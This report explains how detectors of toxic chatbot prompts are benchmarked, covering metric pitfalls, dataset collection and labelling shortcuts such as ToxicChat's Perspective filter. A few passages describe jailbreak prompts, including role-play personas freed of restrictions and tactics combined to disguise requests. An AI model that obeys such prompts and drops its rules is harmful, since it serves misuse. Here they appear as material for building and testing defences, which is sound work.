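# Benchmarks and metrics for detecting toxic user inputs to chatbots

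## What a detector of toxic prompts does and how its errors are counted

A toxicity detector for chatbots is a program that reads a user's message (the prompt) and estimates whether it is abusive, asks for harmful material or is meant to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules. Companies that run chatbots place such detectors in front of the language model that writes the replies. Some detectors are small classifiers, some are commercial moderation services, and others, known as guard models, are language models that read a conversation and output a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". To test a detector, researchers run it on a benchmark, a collection of prompts already labeled toxic or benign, and count how often its verdicts match the labels. The results can easily mislead, partly because "toxic" has several meanings in this literature and partly because toxic prompts are rare.

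### From message to flag

Most verdicts are based on a numerical score. OpenAI's moderation service for developers returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen harm categories, plus a single true-or-false field called "flagged". Meta's guard model Llama Guard generates text whose first word is "safe" or "unsafe", and Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, use the probability of that word to get a score. The operator or the detector's maker then sets a threshold and flags every prompt that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more toxic prompts but also stops more innocent ones. OpenAI warns developers that they may need to recalibrate thresholds and other rules based on its category scores as it upgrades the underlying model.

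Operators can respond to a flagged prompt in ways other than refusing it. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy rather than block prompts automatically. OpenAI's *How to use the moderation API* describes a design in which the check runs in parallel with the chatbot, and the user sees the reply only if the check finds nothing. This saves time, but the operator sometimes pays for a reply that the user never sees. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a flagged question, such as one about virology, may go to a less capable model, while attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer.

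Anthropic's checks also cover files, search results and all other input to the model. Benchmarks can be much narrower. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), for example, introduced a dataset of about 10,000 real chatbot prompts that contains only the opening exchange of each conversation.

### Three meanings of "toxic"

In comment moderation, toxicity means abusive language. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. (Perspective API is a free comment-scoring service that is due to close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) counts a tweet as offensive if it contains any profanity or any targeted insult or threat, veiled or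 direct. Under this rule, a tweet celebrating the end of a terrible experience counts as offensive because of one swear word, though it insults nobody.

A request for harmful content may contain no rude words, as in "how to shoplift", OpenAI's example for its category of illicit advice. Such requests make up most of some datasets. Of the 6,769 unsafe prompts that Inan and colleagues collected for Llama Guard, 3,915 fell under criminal planning and 1,750 under violence and hate.

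Jailbreak prompts are messages written to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules. In one ToxicChat prompt, the user tells the chatbot that it is the real Stephen King, free of all restrictions, and may swear whenever it likes. In another, the user politely asks it to pretend to be an unrestricted bot named Peebo, and asks for nothing else. Lin and colleagues noticed jailbreak prompts during their first round of labelling and gave them a separate label. They make up 1.75% of the dataset, compared with 7.10% for toxic prompts overall.

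Benchmarks combine these meanings in different ways. ToxicChat starts from the definition that Zampieri and colleagues wrote for tweets, and counts jailbreak prompts as a special kind of toxic prompt. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used jailbreak tactics from real conversations to rewrite both harmful and harmless requests, and included the rewritten harmless requests in its data as benign. The Peebo message would probably count as benign by that standard, since it asks for nothing harmful.

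There is a similar mismatch in *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024), which defines a detector's task as finding prompts that may lead a model to produce harmful responses. A request for spreadsheet help that contains swearing poses no such danger, but it is offensive under the rule for tweets. Hu and colleagues test their detector on ToxicChat, so a detector that fit their definition exactly could score lower for letting that request through. In practice, a toxic prompt is whatever a benchmark's labelling rules count as harmful, offensive or a request for such content.

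### Prompts, replies and social media posts

Judging a prompt and judging a reply are separate tasks, and the answers can differ within one exchange. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a safe question, how to buy a tiger in America, and gets an unsafe reply that suggests stealing one from a zoo. They labelled 13,997 prompts, each paired with a reply from a language model, and found 6,769 unsafe prompts and 7,447 unsafe replies, so at least 678 safe prompts drew an unsafe reply. In the opposite and more familiar case, the chatbot turns down a harmful request.

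Whether the chatbot refused is a separate question from whether the prompt or the reply was harmful. Rao and colleagues give the example "How to kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. A correct answer and a mistaken refusal to help with violence are both harmless, so checking the reply for harm would not distinguish them. Rao and colleagues therefore label harm in the prompt, harm in the reply and refusal separately in their dataset. *GLiGuard* (2026) keeps at least part of this division, testing its guard model on five benchmarks for prompts and four for replies.

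In one experiment, a detector judged prompts about as well without the chatbot's reply as with it. Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model on different parts of ToxicChat, and it scored 72.1 with prompts alone, 63.3 with replies alone and 72.6 with both, on a scale where 100 is perfect (the F1 measure, defined below). The difference between prompts alone and both together was not significant. The labels in this experiment concern the user's input, so the result does not make checks on replies redundant. But it does support running an input check without waiting for the reply, which is how Hu and colleagues use it. An operator who checks the prompt can stop a request before any text reaches the user, whereas OpenAI waits until the full text exists to return moderation scores for a reply that appears word by word.

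Detecting toxic chatbot prompts differs from moderating social media. Lin and colleagues observe that people on public platforms mostly post their views directly, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. The harm in a post is in its text and often has a target. Zampieri and colleagues, for example, sorted insulting tweets by whether they attacked an individual, a group or something else. The harm in an instruction lies largely in what the chatbot might produce if it complied. Perspective API's test, whether a comment would drive someone out of a discussion, has no obvious application when the only other party is a machine. Detectors built for social media also transfer poorly to chatbot prompts.

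### Four outcomes and five measures

Once a prompt has a label and a verdict, there are four possibilities. A toxic prompt that the detector flags is a true positive, and one that it misses is a false negative. A benign prompt that the detector flags is a false positive, or false alarm, and one that it lets through is a true negative. Suppose a detector reads 1,000 prompts, of which 70 are toxic, with these results:

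| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxic** | 50 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 70 |
| **Benign** | 30 (false positives) | 900 (true negatives) | 930 |
| **Total** | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence*, also called the base rate, is the share of all prompts that are toxic. It depends only on the data. In this example, 70 of the 1,000 prompts are toxic, so prevalence is 7%, close to the 7.10% in ToxicChat.

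*Precision* is the share of flagged prompts that are toxic: 50 of 80, or 62.5%.

*Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of toxic prompts that the detector flags: 50 of 70, or 71.4%.

The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that the detector wrongly flags: 30 of 930, or 3.2%.

*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is 66.7%.

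The false positive rate and precision both concern false alarms and are easily confused. In the table, benign prompts outnumber toxic ones by about thirteen to one, so a false positive rate of only 3.2% still produces 30 false alarms, more than a third of all flags. Hu and colleagues consider even a 5% rate unacceptable in practice because it would affect too many ordinary users. In the table, that rate would mean about 47 false alarms, compared with 70 toxic prompts in total.

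Precision also changes with prevalence, even when the detector stays the same. One test by Rao and colleagues used 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts. On such an even mix, a detector with the table's recall and false positive rate would have a precision of about 96%, up from 62.5%.

F1 combines precision and recall because either one alone is easy to raise. Lin and colleagues report that Perspective API, at its recommended threshold, had a precision of 90.9% and a recall of 2.7% on ToxicChat. Nearly everything it flagged was toxic, but it missed almost all the toxic prompts. The ordinary average of the two numbers is about 47%. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower number, and here it is 5.3%.

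F1 does not always refer to the same calculation. Zampieri and colleagues ranked the entries in their competition by macro-averaged F1, which is the average of the F1 for offensive posts and the F1 for inoffensive posts. For the detector in the table above, F1 is 67% for the toxic class and 97.3% for the benign class, which average to 82%. A tester could therefore report either 67% or 82% as the F1 of the same detector.

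None of these measures determines how to weigh a missed toxic prompt against a false alarm. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, while a false alarm merely sends the user to a weaker model. Anthropic later retrained the classifier, and in its tests biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%. This drop is not a false positive rate, because computing one requires a count of all benign prompts, including those that were not flagged.

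### Why plain accuracy fails

The list omits the most natural measure, accuracy, which is the share of all verdicts, toxic and benign, that are right. The detector in the table is right about 950 of 1,000 prompts, so its accuracy is 95%. A detector that flags nothing is wrong about the 70 toxic prompts and right about the other 930, so its accuracy is 93%, only two points below that of a detector that catches 50 toxic prompts. Its recall is zero, and its precision is undefined because computing it would mean dividing zero by zero.

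The same thing happens on real data. The test portion of ToxicChat, as Hu and colleagues describe it, has 4,721 benign prompts and 362 toxic ones, so flagging nothing is 92.9% accurate. They measured several detectors at the threshold that gave each its best accuracy. Llama Guard reached 95.5%, OpenAI's moderation service 94.9% and their own method 97.7%. A deliberately crude detector, which looks only at how strongly a language model favours "Cannot" as the first word of its reply, reached 94.6%. These accuracies are all within about three points of each other and within five points of flagging nothing, but the small gaps hide large differences in recall. When Hu and colleagues allowed each detector to flag 1% of benign prompts, the crude detector caught 34% of the toxic prompts, OpenAI's service 39%, Llama Guard 50% and their own method 81%. Google advises developers to avoid accuracy for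 imbalanced datasets, and toxic prompt datasets are clearly imbalanced.

### What a benchmark contains, and what its score can tell

A benchmark has four parts: prompts, labels, a split into training and test data, and a measure. For ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues took prompts from a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna and labelled them by hand, after software had set aside messages that were very probably harmless. They then split the data at random into two halves, one for training detectors and one for testing them, so that a detector cannot score well by memorising the answers. Their measures are precision, recall, F1 and the share of jailbreak prompts that the detector flags as toxic. Later users can keep the prompts and labels but change the measure. *ConsisGuard* (2026) reports F1 on ToxicChat, while Inan and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which combines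 precision and recall over all thresholds. The two papers' scores cannot be compared because they use different measures.

A benchmark score can show that one detector did better than another on a given set of prompts, under given labelling rules and by a given measure, but the ranking may not hold on another benchmark. Inan and colleagues ran Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service on test data from both makers. Llama Guard had the higher AUPRC on its own test prompts, 0.945 against 0.764, but OpenAI's service scored slightly higher on OpenAI's dataset, 0.856 against 0.847. Each detector did better than the other on data that followed its own maker's list of harms, so these scores partly measure agreement with the rules behind the labels. On ToxicChat, where the rules belonged to neither company, both scored much lower, with 0.626 for Llama Guard and 0.588 for OpenAI's service.

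## Collecting real conversations between users and chatbots

The companies that run popular chatbots have far more user prompts than anyone else. They often keep this data to themselves for competitive reasons, according to *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a dataset of a million chatbot conversations. Outside researchers therefore host free chatbots and save the logs, gather conversations that users have put online, or ask users for copies of their chat histories. These methods reach different people, so the share of toxic prompts differs between them.

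### What the users agreed to

ToxicChat's prompts come from the Vicuna demo, which people could use for free and anonymously. A notice on the site stated that the service collected users' dialogue and could distribute it under a Creative Commons licence. Lin and colleagues got the Vicuna team's permission to study the logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations collected between April and August 2023 on the same team's website, which also hosted Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two models and compared the answers. Visitors had to accept terms of use that allowed the release of their conversations.

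The makers of WildChat, a dataset first released in 2024, offered free access to OpenAI's models through the model-sharing site Hugging Face in return for permission to publish the conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that users click "OK" on a pop-up to agree that their data may be published or shared, and it questions how many of them read the text or understood what might follow. WildChat's makers mask the personal details that their software detects, and they redact data when a user asks, but *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) notes that the conversations often still contain private or identifying information.

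Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built their dataset, *ShareChat*, from conversations that users chose to make public, rather than by hosting a chatbot. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all let users turn a conversation into a public web page. Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for the addresses of these pages and downloaded 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. No researchers had asked the users to share them. Yan and colleagues consider this an advantage because people who know that researchers will read their messages may behave better than usual.

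### From raw logs to a released dataset

Lin and colleagues randomly sampled conversations from March 30 to April 12, 2023, the two weeks after Vicuna's release. They wanted the dataset to have the same share of toxic prompts as the site, which a search for suspicious words would not have given them. But two weeks is a short period, and many early visitors were probably trying out a new chatbot rather than using it for work.

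Lin and colleagues then discarded non-ASCII characters and prompts of fewer than three words, because very short messages are hard to judge without context. They kept only the prompts that a language detector identified as English, so the released data are more than 99% English. They replaced email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses with placeholders to hide people's identities while keeping the sentences intact. Since some personal details could have slipped through, they labelled the prompts themselves instead of hiring crowd workers. Finally, they removed unsuitable prompts by hand, which cut the collection from 10,355 prompts to 10,166.

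These filters limit what the benchmark can test. They exclude two-word insults and, with rare exceptions, threats in Portuguese. The restriction to opening messages matters even more, because it means ToxicChat can't be used to test whether a detector catches a user who starts innocently and works up to a harmful request. It may also have raised the share of toxic prompts. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analysed 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that users tended to put adversarial and explicit prompts near the start. If visitors in the demo's first weeks did the same, their opening messages were more often toxic than their messages overall.

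Zheng and colleagues filtered much less. They tried to remove conversations with personal information but kept unsafe messages, duplicates and low-quality text so that the data would reflect what the site received. When they sorted a sample of prompts into 20 topics, two contained many near-identical prompts built from templates, which scripts may have submitted in bulk.

Repetition is a bigger problem in WildChat's later, larger release. A single script that sends one prompt thousands of times can shift a dataset's toxicity rate. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with the release's 3.2 million public conversations and removed exact duplicates, conversations already in the first release and those not in English, which left about 1.02 million. A filter for repeated seven-word sequences then removed three quarters of these.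 *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the number of daily conversations late in the collection period. It also excluded 3,099 IP addresses, fewer than 0.2% of the total, which removed about 677,000 conversations, or 21%.

The public copy of this larger WildChat release is also a poor source of toxic prompts. Its creators removed 1.54 million toxic conversations before publishing the other 3.2 million. *WildChat-4.8M-Full* includes the toxic conversations, but applicants are asked on its dataset card to explain in detail why they need them. A tester could use the public copy to count false alarms on ordinary prompts, but not to measure recall. Even that count could be too low for a detector that resembles the filtering software, because the public copy would also lack harmless conversations that the software wrongly flagged.

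### Who the users were, and who is missing

LMSYS-Chat-1M includes 25 models and about 210,000 IP addresses, which Zheng and colleagues treat as users. They write that most were hobbyists and researchers interested in trying the latest models. Everyday users and people from other professions may be underrepresented. The same is probably true of ToxicChat, which comes from the same website. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that busier services such as ChatGPT would better reflect the range of people and languages, but they had no access to that data.

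Even on this one website, the rate varied widely by model. Zheng and colleagues counted the conversations in which OpenAI's moderation service flagged at least one user message. The share was 2.3% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 3.2% for Vicuna-13B (the model with the most conversations) and 22.8% for the larger Vicuna-33B. These counts include repeated prompts, so a small group of persistent users could explain much of the gap.

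WildChat attracted people who wanted to use OpenAI's models for free and without an account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that they may have had lower incomes, lived in countries where ChatGPT was banned, or wanted to test the limits with explicit or prohibited requests. Heavy users are more common in WildChat than in a random sample of people using Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The Copilot logs would make a useful benchmark of ordinary use, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, which analyses them, states that they cannot be released.

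ShareChat contains conversations from five commercial chatbots, but only those that users chose to share. Yan and colleagues expect people to share what they consider appropriate or valuable, which would leave out many of the messages that a detector should catch. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of the conversations and Claude for less than 1%. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 1.3% of user messages on Perplexity, which is built around web search, and 4.0% on Grok.

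Complete chat histories avoid some of this selection, because people wrote many of the messages before any researcher approached them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses the full ChatGPT histories that 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported, which contain 202,590 conversations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses more than 1.1 million prompts that 2,626 paid volunteers in the United States sent to ChatGPT and Gemini. People can still decline to share an embarrassing history, and the most abusive users may be the least likely to volunteer.

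Histories this complete are also hard to publish. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected 138,000 conversations from 300 people who used their right under European data protection law to obtain their own records. The researchers do not share the data with third parties and will delete it within three years of the project's end. This protects the donors but prevents anyone else from testing a detector on the same prompts.

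Outsiders can request *sharetrawl*, a 2026 collection that extends ShareChat to 244,484 shared conversations on nine platforms. Its maintainers keep toxic output and update the collection weekly, partly because older public datasets lag behind current use by 6 to 12 months. Anyone who downloads it must delete conversations that the maintainers later remove. A tester who wants to repeat someone else's result would therefore need the same week's version, minus any conversations removed since.

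### How often users send toxic messages

Yan and colleagues compare the rate in ShareChat with the rates in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, using results from OpenAI's moderation service for all three. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an older figure from OpenAI, the share of the company's randomly sampled traffic that fell into at least one category of undesired content.

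| Data | Share toxic | What was counted | How toxicity was judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 7.10% | First user messages | Labels by the researchers, after software set aside probably harmless prompts |
| WildChat | 6.05% | User messages | OpenAI's moderation service |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | User messages | OpenAI's moderation service |
| ShareChat | 2.9% | User messages | OpenAI's moderation service |
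| OpenAI traffic, 2022 | 3.4% | Randomly sampled texts | Labels under OpenAI's own rules |

The toxicity rate in the table is more than twice as high for ToxicChat as for LMSYS-Chat-1M, but the two datasets come from the same website, and much of the difference could be due to how the researchers judged toxicity. On ToxicChat, the 2023 version of OpenAI's service flagged 11.7% of the prompts that Lin and colleagues had labelled toxic, and 84.3% of its flags were correct. Since they labelled 7.10% of prompts toxic, the service would flag only about 7.10% × 0.117 / 0.843, or 1%, of the same prompts. The other rates in the table come from OpenAI's service, but they are not fully comparable with each other either, because OpenAI updates the service over time. Rates also differ between automatic tools. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flagged 4.1% of ShareChat's user messages, compared with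 2.9% for OpenAI's service.

The rate also depends heavily on whether conversations or messages are counted. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's service flagged 5.4% of conversations, compared with 3.08% of user messages. A conversation counts as unsafe if any message in it is flagged, including the chatbot's replies, so long conversations have more chances to be flagged. The gap is much wider in WildChat. Its later release excludes 1.54 million conversations as toxic, about a third of the total, while the 6.05% in the table is the share of toxic user messages in an earlier version. Later users and different rules for toxicity may also have contributed to this gap.

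The sources also differ in time, place and product. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which compares user behaviour in ShareChat and WildChat, cautions that any contrast between them mixes the effects of collection method, geography and model version. OpenAI's figure of 3.4% predates ChatGPT. Markov and colleagues describe the inputs OpenAI received at the time as much longer than typical public texts and often containing worked examples for the model to imitate. These inputs probably came largely from developers building software, so they may be a poor guide to what people write when chatting with a bot.

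WildChat's users agreed in advance to have their conversations published, yet they sent toxic messages at about twice the rate of ShareChat's users. This is some evidence that being watched is not the main influence on how polite users are. Yan and colleagues attribute ShareChat's low rate to people's choice of what to share, which seems the more plausible explanation, although the two groups also used different products.

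Some harms are much rarer than the overall rates of a few per cent. Of the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. In another experiment in the same paper, self-harm makes up 0.09% of randomly selected texts, but the experiment appears to have used about 6,000 texts, so that figure would rest on only about five examples. At a rate of 0.04%, a random sample of 10,000 prompts, roughly the size of ToxicChat, would contain about four that involve self-harm, which is too few to measure a detector's recall on self-harm.

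### Test prompts that no user sent

Researchers can work around this scarcity by writing toxic prompts themselves, having a language model write them, or taking harmful text from sources other than chatbots. OpenAI used both model-written text and text from elsewhere in the 1,680-text test set it released with its moderation research. Markov and colleagues could not share test data from the company's own traffic for privacy and legal reasons, so they drew the public set from language models and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The web pages are not addressed to a chatbot, and the model-written text may not be either. For example, to generate training data, the team instructed a model to write an online forum post about a friend's self-harm, with average writing and some errors. Later researchers nevertheless use the test set to measure how well detectors judge prompts.

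The test set for WildGuard, the guard model from Rao and colleagues, is also synthetic. It began as 1,725 prompts with replies, which people then labelled. The team used OpenAI's moderation service to find potentially harmful messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, had GPT-4 extract jailbreak tactics from them, and combined two to seven tactics to disguise each new request. The prompts are therefore partly based on real behaviour, but this method could not collect tactics that the moderation service missed. On ToxicChat, the service caught only 10.5% of jailbreak prompts. In WildGuard's training data, 1,888 of 86,759 items (about 2%) are prompts from real conversations, half of them harmful and half benign.

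"Real-world" can be a loose description, as it is for Aegis 2.0, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) write in *Aegis2.0* that they took potentially harmful prompts from real-world interactions, in contrast to datasets that rely on synthetic prompts. They drew on four existing collections. In the first, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowd workers were paid to talk to an AI assistant, and Zheng and colleagues count only 143 people behind its 338,704 conversations. The second comes from AI-assisted red-teaming, in which a model helps to write attacks, and the third, Do-Not-Answer, consists of questions that a chatbot ought to refuse. The fourth, a collection of "Do Anything Now" jailbreak prompts, is the closest to real use, but people posted these prompts online to trick chatbots, so they are not a random sample of what users type.

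Written prompts still have advantages. Test makers can include enough examples of each harm, though Ghosh and colleagues point out that child sexual abuse and suicide are poorly represented even in WildGuard's largely synthetic data. Written prompts can also avoid licensing problems. Ghosh and colleagues wanted data that companies could use to train commercial products, and they ruled out ToxicChat because its replies came from Vicuna, whose own training data had licensing restrictions. But a written test set cannot show how common toxic prompts are, because the test maker chooses how many benign prompts to include. Its wording also reflects how the writers imagine harmful requests, or how their models generate them.

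Recent evaluations include few random samples of real chatbot traffic. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports average F1 scores of 90.9 and 92.1 for two sizes of a guard model that checks prompts. The averages cover seven benchmarks: OpenAI's test set, two versions of Aegis, ToxicChat, SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and WildGuard's test set. Only ToxicChat is a random sample of what people typed into a chatbot, and it counts for one seventh of each average. *GLiGuard* averages its prompt results over five of the same benchmarks but leaves out ToxicChat, so its average includes no random sample of real traffic.

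## Labelling rare toxic prompts

The most direct way to label a benchmark is to have people read every prompt, but they then spend most of their time on harmless ones. At ToxicChat's prevalence of about 7%, annotators read about 14 prompts for each toxic one they find. Self-harm made up 0.04% of the prompts that OpenAI sampled, so annotators would have to read about 2,500 to find one case and 250,000 to find 100. Test makers therefore use a detector to choose which prompts people read or to assign the labels, so a test meant for other detectors relies on that detector's judgment.

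### ToxicChat's shortcut

Four researchers, all fluent in English, labelled ToxicChat. In an initial trial, they all marked the same 720 prompts as toxic or benign. They agreed on 96.11% of the prompts and found 7.22% toxic. Agreement would be high even by chance because so few prompts were toxic. Two people who each marked a random 7.22% as toxic would agree on about 87% of the prompts. If the 96.11% counts only prompts on which all four researchers agreed, they disagreed on 28, compared with about 52 found toxic.

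Lin and colleagues then ran Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service on the trial prompts. Neither had a threshold that separated toxic from benign prompts well, but low scores were a fairly reliable sign that a prompt was benign. With a 1% error rate tolerated in each band of scores, Perspective could label 60.71% of the prompts and OpenAI's service 40.27%, so the team chose Perspective. They set the threshold for benign prompts at 10^−1.43, or about 0.037 on its scale from 0 to 1. To flag a prompt as toxic, they used the recommended threshold of 0.7.

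Any prompt that Perspective scored below 0.037 went into the dataset as benign without anyone reading it. In the first batch of 7,599 prompts, this rule labelled 4,668 as benign and left 2,931 for people to label. The team later labelled another 2,756 by hand to enrich the test data. Lin and colleagues state in their announcement of the dataset that people annotated 5,634 of the 10,166 prompts that remained after the final clean-up. The other 4,532, or 45%, are labelled benign based only on their Perspective scores.

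Two researchers read each of the remaining prompts, and the team discussed conflicts until it agreed. The paper also describes a strict majority rule, which required at least three of the four annotators to agree on a label. Two readers could not meet that requirement, so the rule probably applied to the trial.

Finally, the team used GPT-4 to look for toxic prompts among those labelled benign. This check could add missing toxic labels but not remove mistaken ones. It probably did not cover the unread prompts, since its stated purpose was to find examples the annotators had overlooked.

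### What the unread prompts may hide

On the trial data, the shortcut would have missed 1 of 48 toxic prompts, or about 2%, which Lin and colleagues considered acceptable. (A toxicity rate of 7.22% implies 52 toxic prompts, and they do not explain the difference.) But one miss in 48 is weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.05% to 11%.

If 7.10% of the first batch is labelled toxic, as in the whole dataset, that is about 540 prompts. A miss rate of 2% would then leave about 11 more toxic prompts among the 4,668 that nobody read, and a miss rate of 11% would leave about 67. Both figures may be too low, because the team chose the threshold using the same 720 prompts they then used to count the misses.

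The hidden prompts are also unlikely to be typical of toxic prompts. One of the team's examples of toxicity without toxic words is a polite request for a ranking of races by IQ, and a tool built to detect rude comments could easily give it a low score. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), so it could have missed a toxic request at the end of a jailbreak prompt with a long, harmless opening.

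The shortcut inflates Perspective's measured performance. Any toxic prompt in the first batch that Perspective scored below 0.037 counts as benign, so its recall on the batch at that threshold is 100% by construction. If a better detector flagged these mislabelled prompts, its correct answers would count as false positives. If there were 67 of them, about half would be in the test data, and a perfect detector would appear to have a precision of only 92%. Hartmann and colleagues found the same circularity in other toxicity research, where Perspective supplied the labels and then served as the standard for models trained on them. On ToxicChat, the advantage is small at the recommended threshold of 0.7, where Perspective caught only 2.7% of toxic prompts. It matters more for measures that use the whole range of scores.

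Lin and colleagues say they tested detectors only on the human-read part of the test data, because they expected the likely harmless prompts to have little effect on the results. Leaving out the unread prompts means that a detector is neither penalised nor credited for flagging a toxic prompt among them. It also changes the prevalence of toxic prompts. If all the toxic labels are in the human-read part, about 13% of that part is toxic, compared with 7% of the whole dataset.

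Scoring a detector only on the prompts that people read leaves recall unchanged, because these include every prompt with a toxic label. Precision stays the same or rises, because any false alarms on unread prompts no longer count. The false positive rate can nearly double. If a detector wrongly flags 50 benign prompts, all of them read by people, its false positive rate is 1.1% on the 4,721 benign prompts in the whole test half, but 2.0% on the roughly 2,490 that people read.

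Later researchers have used both versions. Hu and colleagues tested on 5,083 prompts, the whole test half. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a ToxicChat test set of 2,853 prompts, about the size of the human-read part. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) uses only the 5,654 human-annotated prompts from a later version of the dataset.

Even the original paper seems inconsistent. It reports a precision of 6.3% and a recall of 77.3% for HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. With 362 toxic prompts in the test half, these figures imply that HateBERT flagged about 4,400 prompts. The human-read part contains far fewer prompts than that, so the figures probably cover the whole test half.

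Researchers may not be able to reproduce the filtering, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which rescoring another dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, with a later version cut the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49%. Once Jigsaw closes the service, rerunning the filter will be impossible. Researchers could still read the 4,532 unread prompts, which would be more informative than rerunning the filter.

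### Searching for rare harms

In the procedure Markov and colleagues described in 2022, OpenAI used its detector mainly for active learning, in which the model being trained helps choose the examples that people label next.

The team first drew a large random sample of the company's traffic, masked personal information and scored every text with the latest version of the detector. They then chose texts for labelling in three ways:

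- at random, so that part of the data still reflected ordinary traffic
- at random from texts that scored above a threshold in some category, which were likely to be harmful
- from texts whose score in a category was closest to 0.5, where the detector was least certain

They combined the three groups and weighted each kind of text by the square root of its count, so that common kinds did not crowd out the rest. A kind with 100 times as many texts as another would get only 10 times the weight. After people had labelled the selected texts, the team retrained the detector and could repeat the process.

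To test the method, Markov and colleagues trained a detector on 6,000 labelled public texts and then ran three rounds of selection. In each round, the current detector scored 500,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic, and the team labelled about 2,000 of them. They repeated the experiment with purely random selection. The table shows how often the labelled texts fell into each category and how many texts annotators had to read to find each case.

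| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Texts read per case, random | Texts read per case, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 67 | 4 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 588 | 32 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 208 | 10 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 182 | 16 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 1,111 | 54 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 417 | 41 |
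| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 3,333 | 149 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 400 | 23 |
| Any undesired category | 3.4% | 40.5% | 29 | 2.5 |

Active learning found between 10 and 22 times as many cases as random sampling, depending on the category. The largest gain, for hateful threats, is the least certain because the random sample of about 6,000 texts contained only two (0.03%). After three rounds, the detector trained with active learning had improved more in every category than the one trained on random texts, as measured on about 5,500 separate texts from the same traffic.

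However, the selected texts would make a poor test set. About 40% are undesired, far more than in ordinary traffic, and they over-represent harms that the detector already partly recognises. If the detector scores some kind of self-harm message near zero, only the random group can reveal the mistake, and that group contains very few cases of rare harms. ToxicChat's first batch had no random group, because nobody read any of the low-scoring prompts.

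A test maker can search efficiently and still estimate the true rate by recording each item's chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this for posts that break its rules. A high risk score makes a post more likely to enter the sample, but every post has some chance. The estimate then weights each sampled post by the inverse of its chance, so a post with a 1% chance counts as 100 posts. This method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same amount of labelling.

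ToxicChat could have used a simple version of this method. Reading a random tenth of the low-scoring prompts in the first batch would have added about 467 prompts to the 2,931 that people read, and each toxic prompt found in that sample would have counted as ten in the estimate. If readers had found none, the upper limit on the number of undetected toxic prompts would have fallen from about 67 to about 37.

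Relying too heavily on the risk score to choose what to label can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate reliance on the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46% compared with ignoring it. Much heavier reliance made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with moderate reliance, because a few items that were unlikely to be selected had very large weights and dominated the estimate.

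### Auditing the annotators

Human labels need checking too, but an annotator's rate of agreement with an auditor has the same flaw as plain accuracy. At the rate the table gives for random sampling, an annotator who never marked anything as self-harm would agree with a perfect auditor 99.91% of the time.

Markov and colleagues instead audited 20 texts for each category. They chose ten that annotators had labelled as belonging to the category, to find the annotators' false alarms. They chose another ten that the detector had given a probability above 50%, to find cases the annotators had missed. They then computed the annotators' F1, treating the auditor's labels as correct.

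Suppose the auditor confirms eight of the first ten and says that seven of the second ten belong to the category. The annotators had marked five of those seven and none of the other three. That gives 13 true positives, 2 false positives and 2 false negatives, for an F1 of 87%. An annotator who missed most self-harm cases would score much lower, and the team would know which part of the instructions to explain again.

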